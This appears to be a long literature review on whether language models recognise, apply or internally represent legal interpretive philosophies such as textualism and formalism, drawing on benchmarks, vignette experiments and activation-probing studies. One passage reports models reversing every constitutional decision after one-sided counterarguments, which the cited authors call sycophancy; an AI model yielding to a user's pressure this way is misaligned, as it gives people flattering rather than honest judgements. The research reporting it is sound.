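Using a textualist's tool also doesn't make a court textualist. In one of the benchmark's examples of dictionary use, a lower court had found the word "moneys" in a statute unambiguous, and the appeals court quoted dictionaries to show that it was ambiguous, which a purposivist could also have done.

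Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, came closer to testing for a philosophy. They used the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's distinction between a "formal" style, in which judges apply rules mechanically and leave policy to the legislature, and a "grand" style, in which judges treat law as unfinished and consider social and economic consequences. Four upper-year law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. Even after weeks of training, their agreement reached only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

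The models' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the paragraphs a model calls formal really are) with recall (how many of the formal paragraphs it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. GPT-4 scored 0.22 when its prompt contained the students' definitions, 0.45 with their examples and 0.34 with their step-by-step decision chart. With the definitions, it found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it called formal were actually formal. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model pretrained on legal text, scored 0.70 after Thalken and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the labelled paragraphs.

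So a prompted model can fail to draw a distinction that a small network can learn from a couple of thousand examples, which is a reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that a model lacks the information. However, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so LEGAL-BERT's success doesn't show that it represented the two styles before fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.70 depends on vocabulary. To find enough examples of the rarer classes, Thalken and colleagues oversampled paragraphs containing terms such as "plain meaning" and "dictionary" for the formal style, or "legislative history" and "committee report" for the grand style. This was sensible, but it probably tied the labels more closely to those words, and the comparison did not include a classifier based on word counts.

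The fine-tuned model reproduced the history that legal scholars describe. Across opinions from 1870 to 2014, formal reasoning declined after 1905, gave way abruptly to the grand style in 1937, when the Court began to accept economic regulation, and recovered in the 1980s. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes another automatic analysis, which found that some kinds of discussion about language became more common in Supreme Court opinions between 1986 and 2018. This fits the rise of textualism. Both trends suggest that the labels are reasonable in aggregate, but a change in judges' vocabulary could also produce them.

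### LePhilBench

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. They tested ten recent models on a benchmark called LePhilBench. They collected 489 Supreme Court cases decided between 2005 and 2025, each with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. For 110 of these cases, three law-trained annotators read both opinions and answered fourteen questions about each, taking more than an hour per case.

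Every question offers two opposing views and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". The ninth question contrasts textualism with purposivism. Others contrast formalism with pragmatism, originalism with living constitutionalism, and modern American conservatism with liberalism, the pair closest to politics.

Any two annotators gave the same answer 69.08% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

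κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if annotators chose answers at random in the overall proportions. Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.474, which implies a chance agreement of about 41%. The observed agreement is therefore slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a level researchers conventionally call moderate.

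Text versus purpose was one of five easier questions, along with formalism, judicial restraint, deference to government, and whether law should have a uniform meaning. On these, the annotators agreed with one another 76.4% to 81.2% of the time, and the models agreed with the annotators 75.3% to 78.9% of the time. The annotators agreed least on formal versus substantive equality (50.8%) and conservatism versus liberalism (53.3%), and the models' agreement with them was similarly low (48.2% and 53.7%). The models also chose "unknown" more often when the annotators were divided.

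On this evidence, current models label interpretive stance about as consistently as people with legal training do. This is much better than GPT-4's results in 2023, even allowing for the different task.

The figures for single questions, though, are raw percentages, which can be high simply because one answer dominates. Suppose 85% of opinions were textualist, and two annotators ignored the opinions and each answered "textualist" at random 85% of the time. They would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of opinions. If most opinions on the modern Court count as textualist, which seems plausible, then agreement in the high seventies is less impressive than it sounds. A kappa for the ninth question alone would measure how far agreement exceeds chance.

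The labels are also partly comparative, because the annotators read the two opinions in a case together. Every model's labels matched the annotators' more closely when the model was given both opinions than when it was given one. Ginsburg's opinion in *Yates*, for example, looks purposivist beside Kagan's dissent, but it might pass for textualist on its own because of its close attention to headings and word lists. A probe applied to one opinion at a time would have to predict labels that depend partly on the other opinion in the case.

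The case outcome may also have affected the models' labels. The models were told that the outcome was context and that they should not infer a philosophy from it, but a later instruction lists "the case outcome" as the last thing to weigh. It would be better to remove that line when using a model to write labels for training a probe.

### Predicting a ruling from fourteen numbers

In the second LePhilBench task, a model predicts how a judge will rule without being told who the judge is. It receives the facts, a yes-or-no legal question and a profile of the judge on the fourteen dimensions. Zheng and colleagues built the profiles from labels that models had given to each judge's earlier opinions. For each dimension, they coded the first view as −1 and the second as +1, then averaged the opinions that had a clear label. A judge with six textualist opinions, two purposivist ones and two unclear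 ones would score (−6 + 2)/8 = −0.5 on text against purpose.

Each case appears twice, once with the judge who wrote the Court's opinion as the target and once with the judge who wrote the dissent. Without a profile, the two prompts are identical, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets one right and one wrong, which fixes its accuracy at 50%.

| | Without a profile | With a profile | Change (points) |
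|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the Court's opinion | 90.88% | 82.94% | −7.94 |
| Author of the dissent | 9.12% | 40.55% | +31.42 |
| Overall | 50% | 61.74% | +11.74 |

The rise in overall accuracy matters because it shows that the profiles carry some information the models can use. A meaningless profile could also have moved the models away from their usual answer and towards the dissenters, but they would then have lost as much accuracy on the Court's authors as they gained on the dissenters.

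The effect is modest, however, and varies widely between models. Overall accuracy with a profile ranged from 51.52% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 71.21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even when given a dissenter's profile, the models on average predicted the Court's answer about 59% of the time.

Political ideology could explain part of the gain, since a model might infer that the judge is a conservative and predict the conservative result. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing the conservatism–liberalism score from profiles that gave more weight to recent opinions. These profiles raised accuracy by 11.9 points with all fourteen scores and by 10.14 points without the political score. So the models don't need the explicit political label, but they could probably reconstruct much of it from the other thirteen scores, which include views on equality, minority rights and government power.

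They also tried each score alone, and thirteen of the fourteen improved accuracy at least slightly. The exception was the score for following precedent. The score for text against purpose did improve accuracy, so it has some predictive value by itself, but this result doesn't separate it from politics either.

### Remembered cases and recognisable judges

The 90.88% in the first row of the table is suspiciously high. All these cases had at least one dissent, and always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court only 57.27% of the time. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on fifteen years of Supreme Court data to learn the justices' preferences and jurisprudential commitments. It predicted 82% of case outcomes in the most recent term. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but general-purpose models probably didn't beat a specialised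 one by reasoning from a short summary of the facts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the Court's decision.

A model could also use memorised details of a case to identify the anonymous judge. If the profile is strongly originalist and textualist, and the model has memorised that Clarence Thomas dissented, it can match the profile to him and give the memorised answer. It would get the right result without working out what an originalist would do with the facts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such prior knowledge may contribute, and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases and with counterfactual profiles. For example, a researcher could take a case that was not in the model's training data, replace a textualist profile with a purposivist one, and check whether the prediction changes as the case's text and purpose would require.

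The earlier step, in which models label opinions, has a similar weakness, because a model may recognise an opinion's author even when the name is removed. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, measured judges' style by how often they used function words such as "the" and "of", which other researchers had found to be a useful "stylistic fingerprint". The model may also have read law review articles that call the opinion textualist. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models had memorised cases from the European Court of Human Rights, especially the widely discussed ones, and divided decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court are among the most widely discussed cases.

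Models that know a case don't necessarily rely on that knowledge, though. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested this on CaseHOLD, a set of questions in which a model reads a passage from an opinion and picks the correct holding of the case it cites. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked correctly 74.4% of the time, far above chance. But when the models read the full passage with fictitious case names and citations, their accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the passage evidently contained most of what they needed.

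Labelling an opinion resembles that task because the text contains the evidence for the label, so models would probably still recognise textualism in an opinion they had never seen. Predicting a vote depends more on memory, because the facts don't contain the answer. The labelling results are therefore better evidence of recognition than the prediction results, even though prediction seems harder.

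### Arguments from German and Czech courts

American judges often state their interpretive method in their opinions, and commentators repeat it, which makes the method easier for a model to recognise. European courts are a useful check because their legal traditions classify interpretive arguments differently.

In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) annotated 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court for four canons, here meaning types of interpretive argument. Grammatical arguments rely on the meaning of the words, systematic arguments on the surrounding law, and historical arguments on what the legislature wanted. Objective-teleological arguments rely on the nature of the regulated subject and on underlying principles, without reference to the legislature's intentions. An American purposivist who cites a committee report would be making a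 historical argument under the German classification, so purposivism doesn't correspond to any single German category.

Ringe tested four models on seven yes-or-no tasks. Three were to find the court's own interpretive claims and the sentences that support them, and four were to identify the canons. Average F1 ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, depending on the model and prompt. On the canon tasks, where a quarter of the examples were positive, answering "yes" every time would score 40. The models averaged 82.9 on grammatical arguments, about 70 on both historical and teleological arguments, and 58.4 on systematic arguments.

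When models made errors, they tended to label a sentence as grammatical interpretation if it contained "Wortlaut", the German for "wording", and as systematic interpretation if it cited any second provision. They also missed sentences that continued an argument without such a cue. The high score for grammatical interpretation may therefore be partly due to models recognising particular words. The test sets are small, and one doctoral student supplied all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have agreed.

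A sentence's canon can also depend on what the court is using the sentence to prove. In one decision, the court notes that section 46 of the electoral law refers to a "redetermination" of the election result. The court uses this to explain an expression in section 37, which makes the argument systematic. It would be grammatical if the court were interpreting section 46 itself. To classify the sentence correctly, a probe would need activations that reflect the wider argument as well as the sentence.

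Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, labelled 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts to create the MADON dataset. Annotators marked eight types of argument in each paragraph, then judged whether the decision as a whole was formalistic. They agreed fairly well on the overall judgement (kappa 0.65) but poorly on some types of argument. For linguistic arguments, the type closest to textualism, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 in the first part of the work and 0.28 in the second. Better definitions, more examples and flowcharts improved agreement only modestly, and Koref and colleagues concluded that the concepts themselves were the main problem.

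The predictors of the overall label help to explain why lawyers can agree on whether a decision is formalistic while disagreeing about which passages argue from the text. Koref and colleagues trained a small network to predict the label from the annotated arguments, and it achieved an F1 score of 91.7%, averaged over the two classes. Arguments from legal principles and values were the strongest sign that a decision was not formalistic. Arguments from purpose and a larger total number of arguments were also signs of this. Systemic arguments, which are formalistic under the theory, made little difference to the prediction.

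Decisions in this dataset are therefore labelled formalist largely because of what the judge leaves out. A probe trained on the overall labels might find a direction that tracks whether the judge appeals to values and purpose, but is not very sensitive to how the judge treats the text. It might even track length, since sparse reasoning was one of the annotators' criteria for formalism and decisions with few arguments tend to be short.

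When the system had to find the arguments itself, its score fell to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best model that classified the whole text directly. The test set contained only 29 decisions, so the difference between the two methods means very little. Both scores are far above guessing, which suggests that models can recognise judicial philosophy outside famous American cases, at least when they are trained on the labels.

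### What a correct label implies about the activations

A model that labels opinions correctly must compute the information needed to tell them apart. If it answers "textualist" for one opinion and "purposivist" for another, its activations must differ in a way that produces the two answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, part of the computation also passes through that text. This does not imply that the model represents stance along a single direction in its activations, or that it would adopt the stance it has recognised when deciding a case itself.

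In one sense a direction is guaranteed, but it is the wrong one. A model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector for each candidate. If it must answer A for textualism or B for purposivism, the difference between the two scores is

score(A) − score(B) = (u_A − u_B)·h

where u_A and u_B are the vectors for the two letters. The direction u_A − u_B therefore separates the opinions the model calls textualist from those it calls purposivist. But the same direction separates formalism from pragmatism on the fourth LePhilBench question, and scepticism from deference on the seventh. It represents the letter A as opposed to the letter B.

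A more useful experiment would record activations while the model reads the opinion, using a prompt that doesn't mention interpretation. The model may compute the judge's stance only when asked about it, and annotation benchmarks can't show whether this is the case. Zheng and colleagues used their models through a commercial interface and analysed only the answers.

Disagreement between annotators would also limit a probe's measured accuracy in such an experiment. Suppose every opinion has a true stance, and each annotator independently identifies it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 80% of the time, p is about 0.89, so a perfect probe would score about 89% against one annotator's labels. It would score about 96% against the majority vote of three annotators.

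Random errors would also shorten the difference-in-means vector. With equal groups and a share ε of each mislabelled, the measured vector is

v_measured = (1 − 2ε)v

so an error rate of 11% leaves 78% of its length and doesn't change its direction. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If annotators tend to call an opinion purposivist when it reaches a sympathetic result, the vector will turn towards sympathetic results, and collecting more opinions won't correct it.

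The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because annotators tend to disagree about the same difficult opinions. In most of the disagreements in the Czech study, both sides had good reasons. Such opinions may have no true label for a majority vote to recover.

LePhilBench keeps each annotator's answers, so researchers could train a probe only on opinions that all the annotators labelled alike. The labels would be less noisy, but this selection would probably favour opinions in which the judge states the method outright, and a word-count classifier is likely to do best on those.

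## Do models follow text or purpose when they apply rules?

A model that correctly labels Kagan's dissent in *Yates* as textualist could still decide the case as Ginsburg did. To find out which stance a model adopts, researchers have to give it rules to apply, preferably in cases where a rule's text and purpose lead to different answers. Legal philosophers had already argued about such cases for decades, and experimenters had tested them on people.

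### New shoes and muddy feet

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the words alone settle the clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for.

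Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, turned this disagreement into an experiment. In one of their examples, John wants to keep his apartment clean and hangs up a sign that forbids shoes in the house. There are four kinds of visitor:

| Visitor | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
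| Barefoot, with muddy feet | No | Yes |
| Barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |

Text and purpose agree about the boots and the clean feet, so only the new shoes and the muddy feet show which one participants follow. Real cases can have the same structure. In *Yates*, Ginsburg thought the fish was like the new shoes, inside the dictionary meaning of the words but outside the purpose. In *Arlington*, Breyer saw the expert's fee as more like the muddy feet. The justices in *Yates* also disagreed about what the purpose was, but participants in the experiment are told John's purpose and only have to decide how much weight to give it.

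Struchiner and colleagues asked 200 volunteers about four rules of this kind. Participants found a violation in 62% of the cases like the new shoes and 22% of those like the muddy feet. The fitted effects of text and purpose can be written as

log-odds of "violation" = c + 3.76T + 2.04P

where T is 1 if the visitor breaks the text, P is 1 if the visitor defeats the purpose, and both are otherwise 0. (The odds are the probability of "violation" divided by the probability of "no violation".) Moving from muddy feet to new shoes adds 3.76 and removes 2.04, a net change of 1.72, which multiplies the odds by e^1.72, or about 5.6. Both considerations matter, but text matters more. The pattern was the same among participants with legal training.

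However, a small change in the questions removed the preference for text. In a later experiment, 364 people rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that someone had broken the rule. When they were not also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, cases like the new shoes averaged 3.46 and cases like the muddy feet 3.54. When they were asked, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. Perhaps the ordinary concept of a rule has a moral component that people set aside once they have answered the moral question separately. Or perhaps the concept is purely textual, and people's moral views influence their answers unless they can express those views separately. Struchiner and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. A preference for text in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of a settled philosophy, even in people.

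### Thirteen models apply the rules

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind on thirteen models. The first compared 115 people with 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The rules concerned shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. Some participants and runs got vignettes already on the web, and the others got matching ones the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

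Both text and purpose affected every model's answers. When someone violated a rule's text, people's agreement that the person had broken the rule rose by 3.08 points out of 7 on the old vignettes and 2.78 on the new ones. For the models, the effect of text was 3.08–4.2 points on the old vignettes and 2.62–3.54 on the new ones. The effect of purpose on the models rose from 1.7–2.56 points on the old vignettes to 2.43–3.19 on the new ones.

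The new vignettes weakened the effect of text in both people and models. The researchers had not expected this, and they take the shared change as evidence that the models were not reciting published answers. This is a fair argument against recall of particular items. But the new vignettes closely resemble the old ones (a guide dog becomes a service dog, and a naughty monkey becomes a squawking parrot), so they do not test whether a model would balance text and purpose the same way for an unfamiliar kind of rule.

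A second experiment used newer and smaller models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. Text still had a larger effect than purpose under every variation. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and the human ones was 0.91.

Despite that resemblance to people, the models differed greatly from one another. In another of the experiments, which allowed only yes or no answers, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% of text-only cases (the new-shoes type) and 18% of purpose-only cases (the muddy-feet type). Gemini Pro's figures were 54% and 46%. The odds of finding a violation were about 37 times as high in text-only cases as in purpose-only cases for Claude 3 Opus, and about 1.4 times as high for Gemini Pro. If these figures reflect adopted stances, two leading models of the same generation adopted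 very different ones.

These figures come from a test of time pressure, in which the prompt told the model it had only four seconds to answer. People rely more on text when they must wait 15 seconds than when they must answer within four, perhaps because the delay lets them suppress a moral reaction. The instruction doesn't change how much time a model has to answer with a single token, and it didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. But when the prompt told the model to reflect for 15 seconds, Gemini Pro's figure for text-only cases rose to 70% and Claude 3 Opus's to 98%, which matches the direction of the change in people. Claude also found more violations in the purpose-only cases, where people find fewer after a delay. Of the four smaller models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to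 reflect.

Nunes and colleagues consider the mixed results evidence against simple memorisation, and they note that these effects were much more fragile than those of text and purpose. Still, the two models that matched people make it harder to infer a model's stance from its answers. Their answers changed even though the case and the models' time to think stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that these models were partly predicting how a hurried or a patient person would answer.

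Actual deliberation had less effect. The last experiment varied how much five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. Most showed no detectable change, although a small one could easily go unnoticed with 60 runs per setting. Claude Sonnet 5 became somewhat less textualist, with its text effect falling from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. In a small sample, the models' written reasoning tended to be textualist even when only the purpose had been defeated. It seldom mentioned the purpose, although the purpose affected all five models' answers. Judging these models by their stated reasons would therefore probably make them seem more textualist than their decisions were.

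The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings for a given case averaged 1.16 among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 among the four models, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers had already set each model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to match the human spread as closely as possible. But they were comparing 115 different people with one network answering repeatedly, and some of the human variation presumably comes from differing views about rules, a source of variation that a single model lacks. The low figure means that a model's verdict on a given case is fairly stable, but the model could still give a textualist verdict on shoes and a purposivist one on dogs.

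### Precedent, sympathy and car accidents

Two studies by the law professor Eric Posner (not the former judge Richard Posner) and Shivam Saran test whether models follow the law when another consideration favors a different outcome. The first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved similarly, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts but failed to make the model decide more like a judge, and they concluded that it was a formalist.

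The second study, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment first run on 61 federal judges, about a hypothetical car accident in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. The French-language article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

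*AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 applied the legally correct law in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), o4-mini (79%), Llama 4 Maverick (75%), and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 (both 50%). Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so sympathy does not explain the judges' low score.

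The range of scores is hard to interpret as a range of philosophies. A model with two options scores 50% by guessing. It would also score 50% if it always chose the law of the place of the accident, provided that the accident happened outside the parties' home state and the two courts appeared equally often. That model would be following a rule with perfect consistency, but the rule would be wrong in South Dakota. GPT-4.1 may score lower than GPT-5 because it is worse at applying the doctrine, not because it is less formalist. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge's low score may reflect a deliberate attempt to avoid an unjust result rather than inconsistency.

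In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, Posner suggested that models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. This is a plausible explanation for why sympathy did not sway GPT-4o. But if published opinions taught models only formalism, GPT-4.1 should have learned it too, so the explanation must also account for why the models differ so much.

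### Following a rule and reading one

These formalist models are not necessarily textualists. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) comes close to equating the two from the legal side, arguing that textualists are committed to welcoming machine judges.

Whether formalism amounts to textualism depends on the sense of "formalism". For the philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose work Struchiner and colleagues build on, it means applying a rule's text even when the result seems wrong all things considered. Such a formalist would send away the visitor in new shoes, much as a strict textualist would. But a formalist in Posner's sense only has to follow established law, and that requirement doesn't determine how the judge would read a statute whose meaning nobody has yet established.

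Suppose that, after *Yates*, another captain throws undersized grouper overboard and prosecutors again charge him under § 1519. A formalist trial judge follows the Supreme Court and holds that a fish is not a "tangible object". A model could follow the same precedent whether its approach to reading statutes is closer to Ginsburg's or Kagan's, so we can't infer its approach from the verdict.

Cases under Wyoming's rule also cannot distinguish a textualist from a purposivist. Both would apply the law of the place where the accident happened, because the rule is clear and nobody disputes that it governs, so a score of 100% is consistent with either approach. A purposivist judge may also give great weight to a statute's goal, which is a legal consideration, and still think it improper to favour a likeable defendant. So the finding that purpose affects models' judgements about shoes is compatible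 with the finding that sympathy does not affect their judgements about war crimes.

*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) points out that textualists disagree about how much context counts. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, what share of people would call various objects vehicles. Telling it that the word came from a ban on vehicles in a park made its estimates slightly more cautious overall. Its estimate for a bicycle was 70% when the word came from a drink-driving law and 82% when it came from a law that raised the punishment for violent crimes involving a vehicle. A purposivist would expect meaning to vary with the aim of the law, but a textualist could accept the same shift as an ordinary effect of context on a word. This complicates using such shifts to measure whether a model follows text or purpose.

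A better test of textualism would use an unclear statute with no controlling precedent and vary the ordinary usage of the disputed word separately from the legislature's goal. The no-shoes design separates the two well, but its texts are so clear that the meaning of "shoes" is never in doubt.

### Originalists on request

A model with no settled stance might still adopt one when instructed. Coan and Surden (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024. They asked each model to write short Supreme Court opinions on whether all bans on elective abortion before viability were unconstitutional, and on whether the Court should overrule a precedent that allowed universities to consider race in admissions. The prompts specified no method, liberal living constitutionalism, a short version of originalism,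 or a long version of originalism. The long version stressed that original meaning is often indeterminate and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning.

The two models agreed on all eight combinations of question and method. With no method specified, they followed the existing precedents, which protected abortion and allowed affirmative action. The prompts asked for decisions "based on the state of the law as of June 1, 2022", which may have encouraged this. The models gave the same answers under living constitutionalism. The short description of originalism reversed both answers, but under the long description the models again upheld the abortion precedent. The article is inconsistent about affirmative action under the long description. Its table lists a decision to overrule, while its discussion describes the models as keeping the precedent.

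Under the short originalist prompt, the models may have imitated what self-described originalists tend to conclude. Coan and Surden note a fairly strong academic consensus that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models rejected it. They suggest that the models may have picked up an association between originalism and political conservatism.

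Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to rewrite their decisions. Both reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden regard this as sycophancy. The wording of the request probably contributed, since asking a model to "rewrite your decision" after a list of one-sided arguments suggests that the decision should change.

The content of the counterarguments matters more for interpretive stance. After the model had upheld abortion rights as a living constitutionalist, Coan and Surden reminded it that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that abortion was widely illegal when the states adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. An originalist would find these points powerful, but a committed living constitutionalist already knows them and has a reply. An adopted stance should determine which objections persuade a model, as well as its first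 answer. In these two models, the instruction seems to have determined the first answer but had little effect on which objections persuaded them. Coan and Surden call their simulation illustrative and do not generalise from it, and both models are far behind current ones. It would be worth repeating the procedure with objections from inside and outside the assigned method, because a model that used the method should give way more often to objections from inside it.

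### Explaining a steady preference

Suppose a current model passed these tests and favoured text over purpose by about the same amount across hundreds of rules. A single direction in its activations could explain this by setting how much weight the model gives the text whenever it applies a rule. The model might instead have many separate habits, such as one for household rules and another for traffic laws, that all happen to favour text. It might also be predicting what a typical person would answer, in which case its "stance" would be that of the people in its training data. The high correlations with human ratings fit this last explanation particularly well, but they do not rule out the others.

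More behavioural evidence could help decide between these explanations. If an instruction that mentions only shoes also made a model more textualist about fish and expert fees, it would be less plausible that the model's answers come from unconnected habits. If a model consistently departed from the usual human answer and gave similar reasons each time, its behaviour would be harder to explain as imitation of the average person. It could still be imitating Scalia, though, and a model that imitated him consistently enough might well use a stance direction.

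Looking inside the model would help, but the no-shoes experiments need some changes first. When a model answers with one token, identical prompts produce essentially identical activations just before the answer. If it says "violation" in 54 runs out of 100, those runs differ from the other 46 because the token is chosen at random, so a probe couldn't learn to separate them. Researchers would need to vary the prompts in ways that change the model's balance between text and purpose without naming either, and then test whether the same direction in the activations tracks that balance for rules about shoes, dogs and vehicles.

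## Probing and steering models on legal material

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests for textualism or purposivism in a model's activations. Research on how models reason internally has concentrated on mathematics, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that little exists on other kinds of reasoning. In the closest experiments on legal material, researchers looked for other things: the facts that matter in a trade-secret case, the constitutional principle behind a ruling, whether conduct breaks a rule, and which side the model is about to favour. These experiments are useful here because a search for interpretive stance would use the same methods on similar texts and could fail in the same ways.

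### Twenty-six facts about trade secrets

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether a model's activations reveal which legal factor a passage describes. Factors are recurring fact patterns that each favour one side in a lawsuit. These come from CATO, an older AI system that organised 26 factors for trade-secret cases, in which a company typically accuses a rival of taking its confidential information. Examples include whether the company protected the information and whether anyone could have worked it out by taking the product apart.

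Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor, such as a company keeping its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A second model labelled the passages and a third settled disagreements, which left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. Human checkers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 sampled passages. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley then trained linear probes on activations from three small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B), averaged over each passage.

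The probes reached AUCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on new passages. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the scores don't show that the activations hold anything beyond the wording. The training and test passages also came from the same generation procedure, so they probably share stock phrases. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest using passages that change the legal facts while keeping the words, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

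Zhang and Ashley also used sparse autoencoders to test whether a few features carry the information. For each factor, they picked the single most informative feature on the training passages. At the best of three layers, these features had test AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00. They chose that layer by its score on the test set, which inflates the figures, though probably not by much, because the best layer typically beat the next one by only 0.011. At a fixed middle layer, the single features still averaged about 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for sets of five features picked at random. It is mildly surprising that individual features match lawyers' categories this well, since the autoencoders were trained without legal labels, but a feature that responds to the phrase "nondisclosure agreement" would also match one of those categories.

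A feature with a high AUC can also fail to make a distinction that matters to lawyers. One CATO factor applies when a competitor could learn the information by reverse engineering, and another applies when the defendant actually reverse-engineered it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single feature for both factors, with an AUC of 0.951 for the second.

Suppose a feature responded equally to these two factors and to nothing else. The negative examples for "actually did it" come from nearly all the other passages, so "could have done it" would supply about 135 of roughly 3,800 of them, or 3.5%. The feature would rank the positive passages above the other 96.5% and do no better than chance on the rest:

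AUC = 0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98

It would look excellent and be useless for telling a possibility from a fact. (The probes on full activations scored higher than this, so they must have separated the two factors fairly well, but differences in wording could explain that.)

A probe for textualism could fail in the same way if most of its negative examples were passages that don't interpret a statute. It could score 0.98 by detecting any statutory interpretation. The negatives should be purposivist passages about the same statutes.

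Vocabulary could still explain the stance probe's success in this experiment. Judges' writing styles and case outcomes can't, because the passages contain no judges or verdicts. The experiment tests only recognition, since the models read about a dispute without having to decide it.

### Five constitutional principles

An informal experiment in 2026 asked language models to decide real Supreme Court cases. The experimenter collected 49 landmark cases, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, and had Claude Opus 4.5 score from 0 to 1 how much each of five principles drove the Court's opinion: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters then read the facts, the legal question, and a note listing the five principles, and had to say how the Court should rule and why.

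The probe was a ridge regression, which predicts a number from the activations and penalises large weights. It used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. For every instruction-tuned model except Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe outperformed more than 99% of the probes trained on shuffled scores at predicting the principle scores. Probes on the base models did not consistently beat the shuffled versions.

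The experimenter's conclusion that representations of these principles usually emerge after pretraining may be premature. Zhang and Ashley's base models gave excellent readings on legal factors, and the two experiments took measurements at different moments. At the end of a question, an instruction-tuned model is about to answer, and is probably already more likely to name one or two of the listed principles than the others. A base model at the same point might continue the text in almost any direction, and several base models produced incoherent text or spam. The contrast could therefore reflect whether the model is about to answer more than whether it has the concept.

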